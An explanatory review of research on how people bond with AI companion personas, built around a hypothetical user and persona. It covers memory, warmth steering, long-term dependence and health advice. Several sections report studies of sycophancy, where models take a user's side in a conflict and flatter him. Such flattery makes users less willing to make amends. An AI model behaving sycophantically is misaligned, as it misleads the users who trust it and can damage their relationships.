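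Daniel knows that Maya is an AI. The second study added the condition closest to his, in which the researchers told some deep-talk participants that their partner was an AI. These participants felt less close to their partner than those who thought it was human (3.72 against 4.17) and wrote shorter answers (about 182 words against 198). Their closeness still rose by about a point during the exercise, so telling people that their partner is an AI weakens this kind of bond but doesn't prevent it.

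The full title of Kleinert and colleagues' paper claims that AI outperforms humans "only when labelled as human", which is more than their statistics support. In deep talk, the AI clearly did better than humans when it was labelled as human, and they did not show that it did better when labelled as AI. But when they tested whether the label changed the size of the AI's advantage, the result was not significant (p = 0.155). Under the AI label, the advantage may have disappeared, or it may have shrunk by an amount that this sample was too small to measure precisely.

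People respond differently to a machine's claims to have feelings. In *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions* (2025), a study of how people open up to a chatbot over two sessions, some participants said they disclosed more when it seemed capable of real feelings. Others preferred an obviously artificial partner because they feared its judgment less. Giving a persona human details, such as a sister, might be a mistake with users in the second group.

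### How human does it have to seem?

If each of these cues makes Maya seem more like a person, then overall human-likeness should predict attachment. Rupprechter and Dienlin tested this in a preregistered survey of 550 people from 64 countries and found that perceived human-likeness strongly predicted attachment to a chatbot. *It's her! Investigating relationship development with social AI chatbots*, a newer version of the study, has a sample of 598 and the same main result. In that version, human-likeness combines three perceptions: that the chatbot has human traits, that it is authentic, and that somebody is present. What users got out of the chatbot and how much they interacted with it explained part of the link between human-likeness and attachment.

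Hwang and colleagues surveyed 303 companion-app users. They proposed that a user's mental model of the AI shapes the parasocial experience, which affects how much the user engages and discloses, and that this in turn produces attachment and dependence. They tested 840 versions of this sequence, one for each combination of their measures, and nearly all of them fitted the data. This is weaker evidence for the sequence than it seems, because people who are keen on their companion will probably rate it highly on most questions.

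The more informative analysis put the competing measures into the same model. Among users' beliefs about the AI, only agency, meaning its perceived capacity to think, plan and remember, consistently predicted the parasocial experience. General human-likeness and the perceived capacity to feel did not. At the next step, only scores on the Parasocial Interaction Scale consistently predicted how much people engaged and disclosed, and only engagement consistently predicted attachment.

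The middle step has the same flaw as the Replika scale, since it uses a measure of friendship to help predict attachment. The order of events is also uncertain, because about half of the sequences still worked when Hwang and colleagues swapped the two middle steps. The finding about agency suggests that Daniel may bond with Maya partly because she follows what he says and asks sensible questions, and that a company could give her a robot's name and voice without losing much of the effect.

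Users' accounts fit this fairly well. Users in *She's Like a Person but Better* (2025) valued emotional resonance, but also things no person can offer, such as constant availability and unlimited tolerance. Many were deeply attached to a chatbot but denied that it was sentient or had rights.

### Remembered details

On the second evening Maya, an AI persona, asks the user, "Did you ring your brother?" Remembering such a detail may seem to be the strongest cue for trust. Companies promote memory heavily, and many discussions of AI risk assume that personalisation, which means adapting replies to what a system knows about the user, makes a persona hard to resist.

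Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, put this to the test at Google DeepMind. In their randomised trial, 992 people completed five daily conversations of 15 to 20 minutes about their relationships with others. In the memory group, the model received summaries of all the earlier conversations. In the survey group, it received the same profile every day, which an AI had written from a long questionnaire about the participant's life, hobbies and personality. The control group's model knew nothing about them. (Everyone had filled in the questionnaire, so the groups differed only in what the model received.)

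Closeness rose by about 0.15 points per session, at practically the same rate in all three groups. Average closeness was 4.16 without personalisation, 4.18 with memory and 4.22 with the survey profile. Participants noticed the personalisation, so the result can't be explained by the personalisation being too subtle to notice. Akbulut and colleagues designed the trial to detect effects of about 0.3 standard deviations, so it could have missed smaller ones, but the differences between the groups were close to zero.

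Two longer trials support this. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, a three-week trial by Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), people felt slightly more understood as the weeks went by, even though the researchers wiped the chat history after every conversation. In Kirk and colleagues' steering-vector trial, access to past chats made the AI seem more like a friend than a tool, but didn't change how appealing people found it. A likely reason is that twenty minutes of conversation already gives a model plenty of material for attentive replies. Daniel, for example, felt understood on the first evening, when there were no past chats to draw on.

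The exact role of repetition is less clear. Every group in the DeepMind trial chatted every day, so the trial can't separate growing familiarity with the chatbot from other explanations, such as getting used to talking about private matters.

Memory did seem to affect participants' behavior. Akbulut and colleagues found that the number of pieces of personal information in the transcripts grew faster in the memory group, even though its members did not rate their conversations as more intimate. In a task after the last session, the AI suggested unusual uses for a household object, and the memory group accepted slightly more of the plausible suggestions than the control group (an effect of 0.17 standard deviations). It did not accept more of the impossible suggestions, the preregistered test of over-reliance.

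Both memory effects are small and come from exploratory analyses that did not correct for the number of tests, so another trial could easily fail to find them. If they hold up, they are worth some concern, because someone who tells a persona more without feeling that the talks have become more intimate cannot easily judge how much to tell it.

### A file and a shared past

The two kinds of personalisation had different effects on people's comfort with asking other people for advice. After five days, participants were more comfortable asking a chatbot than an acquaintance, a friend or an expert. Comfort with human advisers fell in the control and memory groups. In the survey group, comfort with friends and experts held steady, and comfort with experts ended 0.30 points higher than in the control group. The difference for friends was 0.25 points, which was just short of significance after correction.

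Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a model drawing on a large file of facts is recognisably a machine. Friends don't begin a conversation already knowing someone's hobbies, personality scores and employment history, so people may keep such a model in a separate category from human advisers. A model that returns to yesterday's topic behaves more like a friend, which makes it easier to use in place of one. This explanation is reasonable but incomplete, because comfort with human advisers also fell in the control group, whose model remembered nothing. Perhaps any pleasant run of AI advice has this effect and the survey profile somehow interrupts it.

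Akbulut and colleagues have a weaker explanation for why, after the first session, both personalised groups were less willing than the control group to take the chatbot's advice. They suspect reactance, because a stranger who already knows things about you can seem presumptuous, but the memory group's model had no memories to draw on in that session. As they point out, both personalised models had instructions about tailoring replies that the control model lacked, and that wording may have put people off. Willingness rose in every group over the following days, fastest in the survey group.

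### Voice

On the third evening Daniel switches to voice so that he can talk while washing up. There is good reason to expect this to matter, because the theory of computers as social actors singled out speech among other features, and a voice conveys hesitation and tenderness that would have to be spelled out in text. But the trials by Telari, Kleinert and Akbulut and their colleagues all used text, so they don't show whether a voice would strengthen the effects. Akbulut and colleagues think spoken personal advice could feel either more intimate or more uncanny. Kleinert and colleagues similarly suggest that a persona might put people off if it became too lifelike.

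### Agreement

On the fifth evening Daniel asks his question, and Maya answers, "You had to protect yourself. Anyone who loves you would understand that." She has heard only Daniel's side of the story and doesn't ask about the other. Her answer is an example of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of good advice.

Training on people's approval can make a persona too agreeable without anyone intending it. In a common method, people choose the better of two replies to the same message. A second model learns to predict their choices, and the company then trains the language model to produce replies that the second model scores highly. If people choose agreeable replies even slightly more often than their quality deserves, the second model learns this preference along with their preference for accuracy and clarity, and training strengthens all of them. Someone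 in Daniel's position is likely to give Maya's answer a thumbs up that night, but the training data won't include whether he makes up with his brother six months later.

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Gemini and Llama. They used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had judged the poster to be in the wrong in all of these cases, but the models took the poster's side in 51% of them on average. The community's judgments can be mistaken. Companies have also replaced most of these models since, so the current rate may be different.

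Three later experiments involved 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a model that either defended their behaviour or criticised it. After eight exchanges, those with the sycophantic model rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated the model's answers as better, trusted its competence and integrity more, and were more willing to use it again. Participants often described a sycophantic model as "objective" or "fair".

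In the other two experiments, which used written scenarios, Cheng and colleagues varied some of the cues from Daniel's first evening. Making the reply warm and human-like instead of neutral did not significantly change how far people thought they were in the right or how willing they were to make amends. Telling people that an AI rather than a person had written the reply did not significantly change either measure, even though they trusted the supposed AI less and thought its advice was worse.

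In this study, the agreement changed people's minds about equally whether or not its tone was friendly, and regardless of how much they trusted its source. A persona can therefore influence people without a bond, at least on first contact. Attachment may still make people more likely to follow advice, but the study couldn't test this because nobody can get attached to a single reply about an imaginary dispute.

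Cheng and colleagues compared approval only with disapproval, so some of the gap may have come from critical replies making people contrite rather than from approval. They had tried neutral replies, but readers tended to take them as approval. Ibrahim and colleagues addressed this by using a second model call to remove affirming language from the neutral model's replies.

A three-week trial assigned 1,364 people in the United States to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or to no AI. Those with an AI had 12 conversations with it, mostly about questionable decisions, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. People in the sycophantic group felt more understood than those in the neutral group and reported stronger intentions to act on the advice. Their preference for asking friends and family for personal advice over asking the AI was also 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale.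 In the statistical analysis, feeling understood accounted for 59% of this difference, while increased certainty did not explain it.

The sycophantic group also ended up slightly less satisfied with their real social lives (5.51 versus 5.70), though they spent just as much time with other people. These effects are small, and sycophancy was unusually likely to do harm on the topics discussed. But three weeks is short compared with how long some people use a companion app.

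In another of their studies, 500 people tried all three styles without labels and chose one to continue with. The sycophantic AI was chosen by 54.6%, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. A company that let users pick their persona's style, or trained on this kind of choice, would therefore probably end up with many sycophantic personas.

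### When trust is warranted

The experiments measured some kinds of trust but not others. Kleinert and colleagues had planned to measure trust with a game played for real money, but so many participants (47%) handed over the maximum that the game couldn't be used to compare conditions. Their published result is about closeness and shouldn't be cited as evidence that people trust AI more. In the DeepMind trial, trust in the chatbot's competence rose with every session, including in the control group, whose model stored nothing from one day to the next. Trust in that group may have risen because participants got better at using the chatbot.

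Whether Daniel's trust is warranted depends on how often Maya would have reassured him if he had been in the wrong. Suppose she approves of 90 out of every 100 people who behaved well (a number made up for this example) and 51 out of every 100 who behaved badly, as the models did in the Reddit cases. If Daniel starts out thinking he is equally likely to be right or wrong, her approval should raise his confidence that he was right to 90/(90 + 51), or about 64%. If she approved of only 10 out of 100 who behaved badly, her approval should raise it to 90%. The reassurance would feel just as good in both cases, and liking Maya or feeling close to her wouldn't help him tell which kind of adviser he has. He could learn more by starting a fresh conversation and telling the story as his brother would.

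Warmth can also make a persona less reliable, depending on how the company produces it. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that models retrained to be warmer answered more questions incorrectly, and that the increase was larger when the user had stated a belief. So a company that trains Maya to be kinder should check whether her advice has become worse, because her users are likely to feel closer to her either way.

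## How attachment changes over weeks and months of use

Daniel has spent only five evenings with Maya, while about half of the Character.AI users in a survey described below had been on the platform for more than a year. Over that much time, the novelty might wear off, or he might come to need the conversations. There is evidence for both outcomes, and in the largest trial some people experienced both.

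An early study suggested that people lose interest in a chatbot over time. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) describes research by Croes and Antheunis in which 118 people talked to a chatbot called Mitsuku seven times over three weeks. Participants gradually liked it less and told it less about themselves, and by the end they didn't see it as a friend. But Mitsuku used hand-written rules and was much worse at conversation than current models. Skjuve and colleagues interviewed 28 new users of Replika over 12 weeks, and these users described relationships that had grown gradually, as friendships do. They had chosen to install a companion app, so they were probably hoping for a relationship. Neither study varied how the chatbot behaved, so neither can show how a persona's manner affects people over time.

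### A month with a warm or cold AI

Kirk and colleagues varied the persona's manner in two trials with 3,534 people in total. In the main trial, 2,028 UK adults signed up to talk to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the other, 1,506 people from the same pool had one session and answered questions again about a month later.

Everyone talked to the same model, but the researchers varied its warmth with a steering vector, the adjustable direction described earlier. To find the vector, they collected thousands of pairs of replies, one inviting a relationship and one avoiding it, and adjusted the vector until adding it made the inviting reply more likely and subtracting it made the avoiding reply more likely. In the trial, they multiplied the vector by a strength, λ (lambda), before adding it to the model's internal numbers. They used five strengths, from −1 (coldest)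 to +1 (warmest) in steps of 0.5, with 0 being the model's usual manner.

Steering also made it hard for participants to undo their assignment by asking the model to behave differently. When the researchers simulated such requests, models with only written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking behaviour. The steered model shifted by less than a quarter of a point, at settings slightly stronger than those in the trial.

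The researchers also randomly assigned people to discuss either personal and emotional topics or UK policy, and gave half of them an AI with memory of earlier chats. Memory made little difference, as in the DeepMind trial. About 91% of those who began the conversations reached the final session, and dropout didn't differ between groups.

Most of the study's results compare the warm versions with the cold ones, so a difference may partly reflect how unpleasant a cold AI is. The warm versions were probably also more sycophantic. In the researchers' tests, sycophancy scores rose from 37% to 89% as λ went from −1.5 to +1.5. Ibrahim and colleagues found that agreement by itself makes people feel more understood, so the effects below can't be attributed to warmth alone.

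### Liking and wanting

Psychologists who study addiction distinguish "liking", the pleasure an experience gives, from "wanting", the drive to have it again. The two usually go together, but someone who has smoked for twenty years may get little pleasure from a cigarette and still crave one.

Kirk and colleagues measured liking by asking people after each conversation to rate how engaging and likeable the AI was, on scales from 0 to 100. Their main measure of wanting was separation distress, which they assessed once a week with a single statement: "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week." Separation distress is only one part of attachment in the strict sense.

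In the first session, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth session, the gap was 4 points. Ratings of the warm versions had fallen by 0.17 points per session and ratings of the cold ones had risen by 0.19, so about half of the narrowing came from people getting used to the cold versions' formality. First-session ratings therefore overestimate how much users enjoy the warmth a month later. People never found the warm versions noticeably more helpful.

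Over the four weeks, separation distress was 6.04 points higher with the warm versions, a moderate difference given that average scores on this kind of question were mostly in the 40s. Distress rose in every group, by an average of 1.92 points a week, and slightly faster with warmer versions. Feeling understood was also 10.34 points higher with the warm versions, but it declined over the month, and faster with warmer versions. Kirk and colleagues point out that excitement fades in good marriages too, while attachment deepens, but they are more worried here because the sense of connection was fading as well.

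The 6-point difference between the warm and cold versions is better supported than the rise over time. Most of the rise came in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access to the AI, so it looks more like a reaction to loss than a craving that built up steadily. The statement about conversations being finished "this week" also meant something different on the last Friday, because they were finished for good. Some of the sadness may have been about losing a pleasant, paid routine, but that wouldn't explain the difference between the versions, since everyone lost the same routine.

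The researchers also measured attachment through behavior instead of self-report. At the end, they told participants that the servers would be shut down and let them either say goodbye to the AI or finish immediately. Saying goodbye took extra time for no extra pay, yet 44% did so. The odds were about twice as high as among people in a separate trial who had only one session, but people weren't randomly assigned to the two trials, so other differences between the groups may have contributed. However, participants said goodbye to the warm and cold versions at about the same average rate, partly because many said goodbye to the coldest one. Some may have done so out of politeness or curiosity.

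After a month with a warm AI persona, people rated themselves 5.83 points more likely to seek AI companionship in future than people who had talked to a cold one. A month of personal conversations raised this rating by 7.50 points compared with a month of political ones. A single session had no significant effect on the rating a month later. A warm persona may therefore increase demand for similar personas, which is an ethical problem in its own right.

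People who used a warm version of the AI also placed it 14 points closer to "friend" on a scale from tool to friend. This shift appeared by the end of the first week and then stayed about the same, so different parts of a bond may develop at different speeds.

### Why more warmth wasn't always stronger

Engagement, attachment and the wish for future companionship all peaked at about λ = 0.5 and were lower at λ = +1, the warmest version. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the uncanny valley, the discomfort people feel at a robot that looks almost human. The warmest version's displays of emotion and claims to have lived through things may have put people off.

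The researchers tested only five settings, so although the curve they drew through them is highest near 0.5, the true maximum could be at 0.3 or 0.7. Either way, Daniel would probably grow more attached to a Maya who is friendly and interested than to one who tells him every night that she has been crying. A safety rule that covered only the most gushing personas would miss the ones people bond with most.

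Ordinary assistants may be close to that peak. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that the typical 2025 model was about as relationship-seeking as their own model set to λ = 0.28. Scores had been rising by almost a point a year on a ten-point scale. Companies have released many newer models since then, and some now let users choose a cooler tone, so this may have changed.

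### One extra case for every 23 people

Averages can hide people whose liking and wanting went in opposite directions. Kirk and colleagues therefore estimated each participant's trends in liking and separation distress, and grouped people by whether each trend rose or fell.

| | Separation distress rose | Separation distress fell |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking fell | 23.0% | 18.1% |

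The researchers call the group whose liking fell while their distress rose the dependency profile. The odds of fitting this profile were 1.28 times as high for people who had talked to a warm AI as for those who had talked to a cold one. The researchers converted this into a number needed to harm of 23, meaning that one additional person would fit the profile for every 23 people exposed to a warm AI instead of a cold one.

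The calculation depends on the share of people with a cold AI who fitted the profile. Kirk and colleagues give only the overall figure of 23.0%, but their other two numbers imply that this share was about 21%.

- A risk of 21% is the same as odds of 0.21/0.79, or about 0.266.
- Multiplying by 1.28 gives odds of about 0.340 with a warm AI.
- Odds of 0.340 correspond to a risk of 0.340/1.340, or about 25.4%.
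- The difference is about 4.4 percentage points, and 1/0.044 is about 23.

If 23 people talk to a warm AI instead of a cold one for a month, about one more of them should end up with this profile. Most people who fit the profile would have fit it with a cold AI too.

The researchers also compared people who had personal conversations with a warm AI, the condition closest to using a companion app, with people who discussed politics with a cold one. The odds ratio was 1.70 and the number needed to harm fell to 11. These figures would be consistent with a rise from about 18% to 27%.

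The profile is a research classification, not a diagnosis. People fit it if their enjoyment fell and their separation distress rose, even slightly, whether or not they lost sleep, neglected friends or tried to quit. It also includes people for whom the novelty has simply worn off. Separation distress was rising for most people, so a group whose enjoyment falls faster will tend to have more people in the profile, even if their distress is no worse.

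The estimate of one extra case per 23 people is also imprecise. The p-value was 0.025 in a one-sided test, which checks only for an increase in risk, equivalent to 0.05 in the more usual two-sided test. Roughly calculated, the data are compatible with anything from one extra case per ten or eleven people to practically none. Multiplying 1/23 by the number of chatbot users would not give a reliable count of new addicts.

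### No measurable gain in health

A strong wish to keep talking to an AI would be less worrying if the conversations made people's lives better. Kirk and colleagues used standard questionnaires to measure depression, anxiety, loneliness, social connection and general well-being before and after the month, then combined the answers into one score for emotional health and another for social health. The warm and cold versions led to practically the same emotional health, with a difference of 0.00 standard deviations (95% CI −0.05 to 0.05). The difference in social health was 0.04 and not significant.

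The interval for emotional health is narrow enough to rule out all but a very small average effect over four weeks. Both groups were talking to an AI, so this doesn't show that talking to one has no effect.

Discussing personal matters for a month left people with slightly worse emotional health than discussing politics did, by 0.06 standard deviations. To find out whether the personal conversations had done harm, the researchers compared both groups with people who had had a single session. The personal group was about as well as the single-session group, and the politics group was a little better. The researchers suggest that personal conversations were a missed opportunity rather than a direct harm. That is possible, but participants were not randomly assigned to the month-long or single-session trial, and the effects are so small that a modest difference between the two samples could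 account for them.

People felt better right after talking to a warm version, by about 2.5 points more than after talking to a cold one, but this boost shrank over the month. Daniel could feel better after talking to Maya most evenings and still be no happier in March than he was in February.

Kirk and colleagues also ran weekly tasks in which participants and the AI discussed either moral dilemmas or whether to give part of a £5 bonus to charity. They left those results for a separate paper, so the findings here show how a persona's manner affects attachment, but not whether attached people are easier to persuade.

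### ChatGPT's voice and Replika against word games

Researchers at MIT and OpenAI ran a four-week trial with 981 people, who used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned people to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. None of these assignments had a significant effect on loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use. The trial therefore provides little evidence that Daniel's switch to voice deepens his bond with Maya.

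People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes in all four respects, whichever group they were in. But the researchers didn't decide how much anyone used it beyond the minimum, so heavier use may not have caused these outcomes. For example, someone whose partner has just moved out may be lonelier and also talk to ChatGPT more. MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI Study Finds Links Between ChatGPT Use and Loneliness* reports that co-author Cathy Mengying Fang and her colleagues were wary of people concluding that heavier use must be harmful. Guingrich and Graziano point out that the associations were also small, with coefficients no larger than 0.06.

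Neither of the two large trials found that the assigned style of AI made much difference to loneliness or general health. Their results on dependence differ. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, personal topics raised reliance on the AI by 8.61 points, and the gap grew over the month. The MIT and OpenAI trial found no significant effect of personal topics on emotional dependence. The difference may come from the questionnaires, since Kirk and colleagues counted using the AI's advice as reliance, and people who discuss their own problems get more advice they can use than people who debate policy.

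Unlike those two trials, Guingrich and Graziano's had a group that did something other than talk to an AI. They randomly assigned 183 people in an online sample to chat with Replika or play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days, and checked screenshots to confirm that they did. Among the 155 people who finished, they found no significant difference between the groups in loneliness, social health or how people thought the activity affected their relationships. With fewer than 80 people per group, though, they could reliably have detected only differences of nearly half a standard deviation, and would have missed effects as small as those in the larger trials.

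Four weeks after the trial, only 22% of the Replika group said they had kept using it, compared with 62% of the word-game group. This is useful evidence against the idea that companion apps make habitual users of nearly everyone who tries them. It's less informative about people who seek these apps out, because the Replika users were assigned to it at random and many may never have wanted an AI friend. The New York Times's word games are also a tough comparison because they're designed around a daily habit.

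After one and two weeks, the Replika group reported a stronger desire for someone to talk to, for support and for company. By day 21 the difference had disappeared. Guingrich and Graziano interpret the earlier difference as a greater desire to connect with other people. But the questions didn't specify who the company should be, so someone looking forward to the next chat with Replika could have given the same answers.

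### A year on Character.AI

Trials lasting a few weeks can't show what happens over a year. The evidence covering the longest periods of use comes from surveys of people who were already using Character.AI, and it is harder to tell cause from effect in these surveys than in trials.

In *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (2025, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed 1,131 adult users in the United States, 237 of whom also shared their chat histories. Only 11.8% of users gave companionship as their main reason for using the platform, but 51.0% described their chatbot in words such as "friend" or "partner". Among those who shared their chats, 92.9% had had at least one conversation that the researchers classed as companionship. Asking people why they use a chatbot evidently misses much of what they do with it, though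 the researchers defined companionship broadly and some of these conversations were role-play.

Users who used chatbots mainly for companionship reported lower well-being than other users who chatted equally intensively, apparently by about half a point on a seven-point scale. The gap was wider among people who used the chatbots intensively or were more willing to confide in them. Intensive use in general went with higher well-being, so the amount of use alone is a poor warning sign. The intensity scale also includes questions about whether people are proud of using chatbots and would miss them, so high scores may partly reflect enjoyment of a hobby.

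Three problems make such surveys hard to interpret, the first of which is selection. Participants needed more than a month on the platform and at least three characters, which excluded people who had tried it once and given up. The survey therefore describes those who stayed, and they may have stayed because they found it helpful or because they had nobody else.

The second is reverse causation. Companionship use may lower well-being, unhappy people may look for companionship, or both may be true. Zhang and colleagues found that users with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to use the chatbots mainly for companionship, as we would expect if unhappy people look for it.

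*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, September 2026) surveyed 1,182 users, then surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. This introduced the third problem, attrition, the loss of participants between surveys. The 37.1% who answered the second survey included 108 people who had stopped using Character.AI's chatbots and 331 who had continued.

Most of the loss occurred because the researchers couldn't contact the roughly 60% of original participants who were no longer active on Prolific, the website used to recruit them. Nearly everyone else came back. At the first survey, those who returned had tended to be less happy than those who didn't, were less intensive users on the whole, and were more likely to be single.

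The drop in average life satisfaction from 4.99 out of 7 in the first survey to 4.41 in the second is misleading. The first figure covers all 1,182 people, while the second covers only the 439 who returned, who had been less happy from the beginning. Zhang and colleagues estimated each person's chance of returning and adjusted the results for it. This helps with differences they had measured, but not with those they hadn't, such as a new job or a breakup during the year.

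People who used the chatbots intensively at first tended to do so a year later, and they also became more likely to use them for companionship and to confide in them. Among the 331 people who continued, the number who described their use in terms of companionship rose from 173 to 217. Intensive users had about twice the odds of still using the chatbots. Using them mainly for companionship or being willing to confide in them did not predict continued use, so a daily routine may keep people on the platform as effectively as a bond does.

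The study's main claim is that sustained use predicts lower well-being because people spend less time with others. People who were heavy users at the first survey were often still heavy users a year later, and heavy users at the second survey were less happy and spent less time with other people in person. Heavy use at the first survey didn't directly predict lower well-being a year later, once the researchers had accounted for use at the second survey and for how happy people had been at the start.

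But the researchers measured current use, in-person contact and final well-being in the same survey, and they hadn't asked about in-person contact in the first one. They therefore can't show that anyone's contact with people fell, or that the chatbot replaced it. Suppose Daniel's closest friend moves abroad in the autumn. By the second survey, Daniel might see people less, talk to Maya more and feel worse, all because of the move. The link also weakened when the researchers reran their models with simulated measures of use that gave more weight to the first survey. This isn't conclusive, but it is what one would expect if how people felt at the time influenced how much they chatted.

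It is still reasonable to worry that chatbots displace friends, because Daniel can't spend the same hour with both Maya and a friend. The effects on well-being through in-person contact were small, about 0.02 standard deviations. Monthly follow-ups would test this better by showing whether contact with friends falls before or after chatbot use rises.

### Relief from loneliness

Some people benefit, at least for a while. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier studies in which chatbots improved mood and reduced loneliness in the short term, and many of their own respondents said they felt emotionally supported and less lonely. Some of the same respondents mentioned overuse, dependence and withdrawal from other people. In the MIT and OpenAI trial, loneliness fell slightly in all groups over the four weeks. Guingrich and Graziano note that the trial had no group that didn't use the chatbot, so the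 fall could reflect a change in the general population.

A five-week study by Chandra and colleagues followed 149 people, some of whom used a chatbot daily for social and emotional conversations. Those users became more attached to the chatbot but not more dependent on it, and they came to like spending time with other people more. The study is small, but it shows that attachment to a chatbot doesn't have to displace friends.

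A companion app can provide short-term relief without long-term gain. People are likely to open the app when they feel at their worst, and most would feel somewhat better an hour later whatever they did. Even when the conversation helps, the benefit may be gone by morning. That relief can still be worth having, particularly for someone awake at three in the morning. It becomes a problem if it makes the person less likely to ring a friend the next day, and existing studies can't show how often that happens.

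### Who is most at risk

People who most need company don't seem to benefit more from AI companions than others do. Zhang and colleagues found that companionship from a chatbot didn't make up for having few close friends, though they had expected it might. Users with small social networks were less happy whether or not they used chatbots for companionship. Since these users are also more likely to seek companionship from AI, they deserve the most attention, even if the chatbot isn't the cause of their unhappiness.

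Of the chats that the researchers classed as highly disclosing, 18.0% involved suicidal thoughts. A poor reply does more damage in a conversation about suicidal thoughts than in one about work stress.

Loneliness alone may not be the best way to identify people at risk. In Guingrich and Graziano's trial, lonelier people were no more likely to attribute human qualities to Replika, but people who wanted company at the start were (a correlation of 0.40). Those who saw it as more human also said it had affected their social lives more, mostly for the better, though they scored no differently on a separate measure of social health. In the MIT and OpenAI trial, people who trusted the chatbot more and felt more drawn to it were also more emotionally dependent on it, but trust and attraction are hard to separate from the bond they are supposed to predict.

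Guingrich and Graziano also compared 31 Replika users who had signs of psychological vulnerability, such as low self-esteem or mental health problems, with 47 who didn't. The vulnerable group didn't report larger effects on their social lives. This is weak reassurance, because the groups were small and people may not notice such effects in themselves.

All of the trials and surveys whose figures are cited here involved adults, though Kirk and colleagues mention lawsuits over the deaths of young users. None of the trials was large enough to detect rare, serious harm. If a trial follows 2,000 people and finds no serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 2,000, by a standard statistical rule of thumb. Among 100 million users, that would be 150,000 people. Participants in Kirk and colleagues' trial also talked for only five to ten minutes a day, on weekdays, while researchers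 monitored their welfare. The results are a reasonable guide to what happens to a typical adult under those conditions, but not to a lonely fifteen-year-old who talks to a persona for four hours a night.

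## Influence on health decisions

A persona can also affect people's health by influencing choices such as whether to see a doctor, take their tablets or go for a run. Media figures did this long before AI. In 2013 the actor Angelina Jolie wrote in the *New York Times* that she carried a gene variant that greatly raises the risk of breast cancer and had chosen to have both breasts removed. Demand for genetic testing then rose sharply in several countries. Some of the women who asked for a test may have felt close to Jolie. But millions of readers also learned from the article that the test existed and who might need it, and they could act on that even if they had no interest in her.

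When users follow an AI persona's health advice, attachment is only one possible reason. A user who gives up coffee after lunch at a persona's suggestion may have done so out of fondness for the persona, because the advice sounded competent, or because the persona was available at midnight when the user was wondering how to get to sleep. Only the first would be an effect of attachment, and most studies can't separate it from the other two.

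### Fitness influencers and *The Biggest Loser*

People who feel closer to a fitness influencer say they intend to exercise more. Li, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Fitness Influencers on a Social Media Platform*, surveyed 416 people in China who regularly exercised along with influencers' videos during the pandemic. Followers whose bond with the influencer was one standard deviation stronger had an intention to exercise about 0.6 standard deviations stronger. The direct link between video quality and intention to exercise was less than half as strong. Kim, Youm and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Influence of YouTube on Digital Health Literacy*, surveyed 409 viewers of exercise videos. Those who understood health information better had stronger intentions to exercise, especially if they had a strong bond with the video's creator.

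Both surveys measured intentions, only once, among people who already watched exercise videos. Someone who loves exercise will probably also like the people who teach it. Kim and colleagues themselves warn that keen viewers may not exercise regularly.

Parasocial bonds made no visible difference to viewers' exercise in a study that followed them for several weeks. In *A Longitudinal Study on the Effects of Parasocial Relationships and Breakups*, Siegenthaler, Aegerter and Fahr (2021) showed overweight adults in Germany five weekly episodes of *The Biggest Loser*, a reality show in which contestants compete to lose weight. They edited the episodes around one couple and asked each viewer which of the two felt closer. The study was a quasi-experiment because viewers weren't randomly assigned to form a bond. About half of the 149 viewers felt a fairly strong bond from the first episode and the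 rest felt a weak one, and the strength of the bond changed little in either group. Reported exercise followed the same pattern in both groups. When the couple had to leave the show, the viewers who were more upset didn't exercise less.

Viewers in both groups became slightly more confident that they could exercise regularly, so the show may have helped them without any bond. (The study had no group that watched something else, so the weekly questions about exercise could also explain this.)

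This is only weak evidence that bonds don't matter. The analysis includes only a quarter of the more than 600 people who answered the first questionnaire. The contestants also never spoke to the camera, so viewers didn't get the direct address that helps a bond form. Still, the 0.6 from the influencer survey isn't a forecast of how much anyone will exercise.

### Three in four said they followed the advice

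In July 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, tested whether people act on personal advice from an AI (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025, *People readily follow personal advice from AI*). In the trial, 2,302 UK adults talked for 20 minutes with a May 2024 version of GPT-4o, which is now well behind current models. Most participants discussed a health, work or relationship problem of their own, while a control group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 95% of participants came back and reported whether they had followed any advice.

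Of those who had discussed a problem, 75.6% said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of the hobby group. GPT-4o gave advice in the hobby conversations too, so someone who tried a board game it recommended would count. Discussing a problem with a model meant to give advice therefore added about 16 percentage points. There was no group without an AI, so this difference doesn't show how many people changed course because of it. Someone who chooses to spend 20 minutes discussing their bad sleep may already be about to do something about it.

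People who discussed health reported following advice more often (73.0%) than those who discussed relationships (70.5%) or careers (64.8%). All three figures are below the overall 75.6%, so the researchers presumably counted a somewhat different set of participants for them. None of the participants had come as patients, and Luettgau and colleagues think the advice was rarely technical. The 73.0% rate therefore probably applies much better to advice about going to bed earlier than to advice about stopping a prescribed drug.

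The researchers also had an AI model rate how consequential, irreversible and time-consuming each piece of advice was. People followed high-stakes advice about as often as low-stakes advice, and did so in more than 60% of cases even at the top of the scale. They were most likely to follow advice about moderately severe problems and least likely to follow it about problems they called very severe, though 62% still did.

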